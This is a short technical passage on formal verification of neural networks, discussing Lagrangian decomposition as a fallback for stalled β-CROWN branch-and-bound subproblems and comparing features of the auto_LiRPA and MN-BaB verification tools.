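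A more thorough repair would pass the stalled child to a Lagrangian decomposition solver. The weights from β-CROWN's last backward pass, with their signs reversed, give a complete set of multipliers ρ. With the same limits, the decomposition bound at this ρ is at least as high as the β-CROWN bound, and maximizing it over ρ is a concave problem. This requires a second solver, which converges more slowly. It could make sense for a few stalled subproblems near the root, where one proof removes a large subtree, but not for every child in a batch.

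Existing tools have several of the necessary parts. By default, auto_LiRPA sets slopes with one CROWN pass, saves the best iteration and freezes the intermediate bounds. Its documented options do not include comparing two starting points, averaging them, or resetting only the unused slopes. MN-BaB's one-pass DeepPoly bound can find children that need no optimization.
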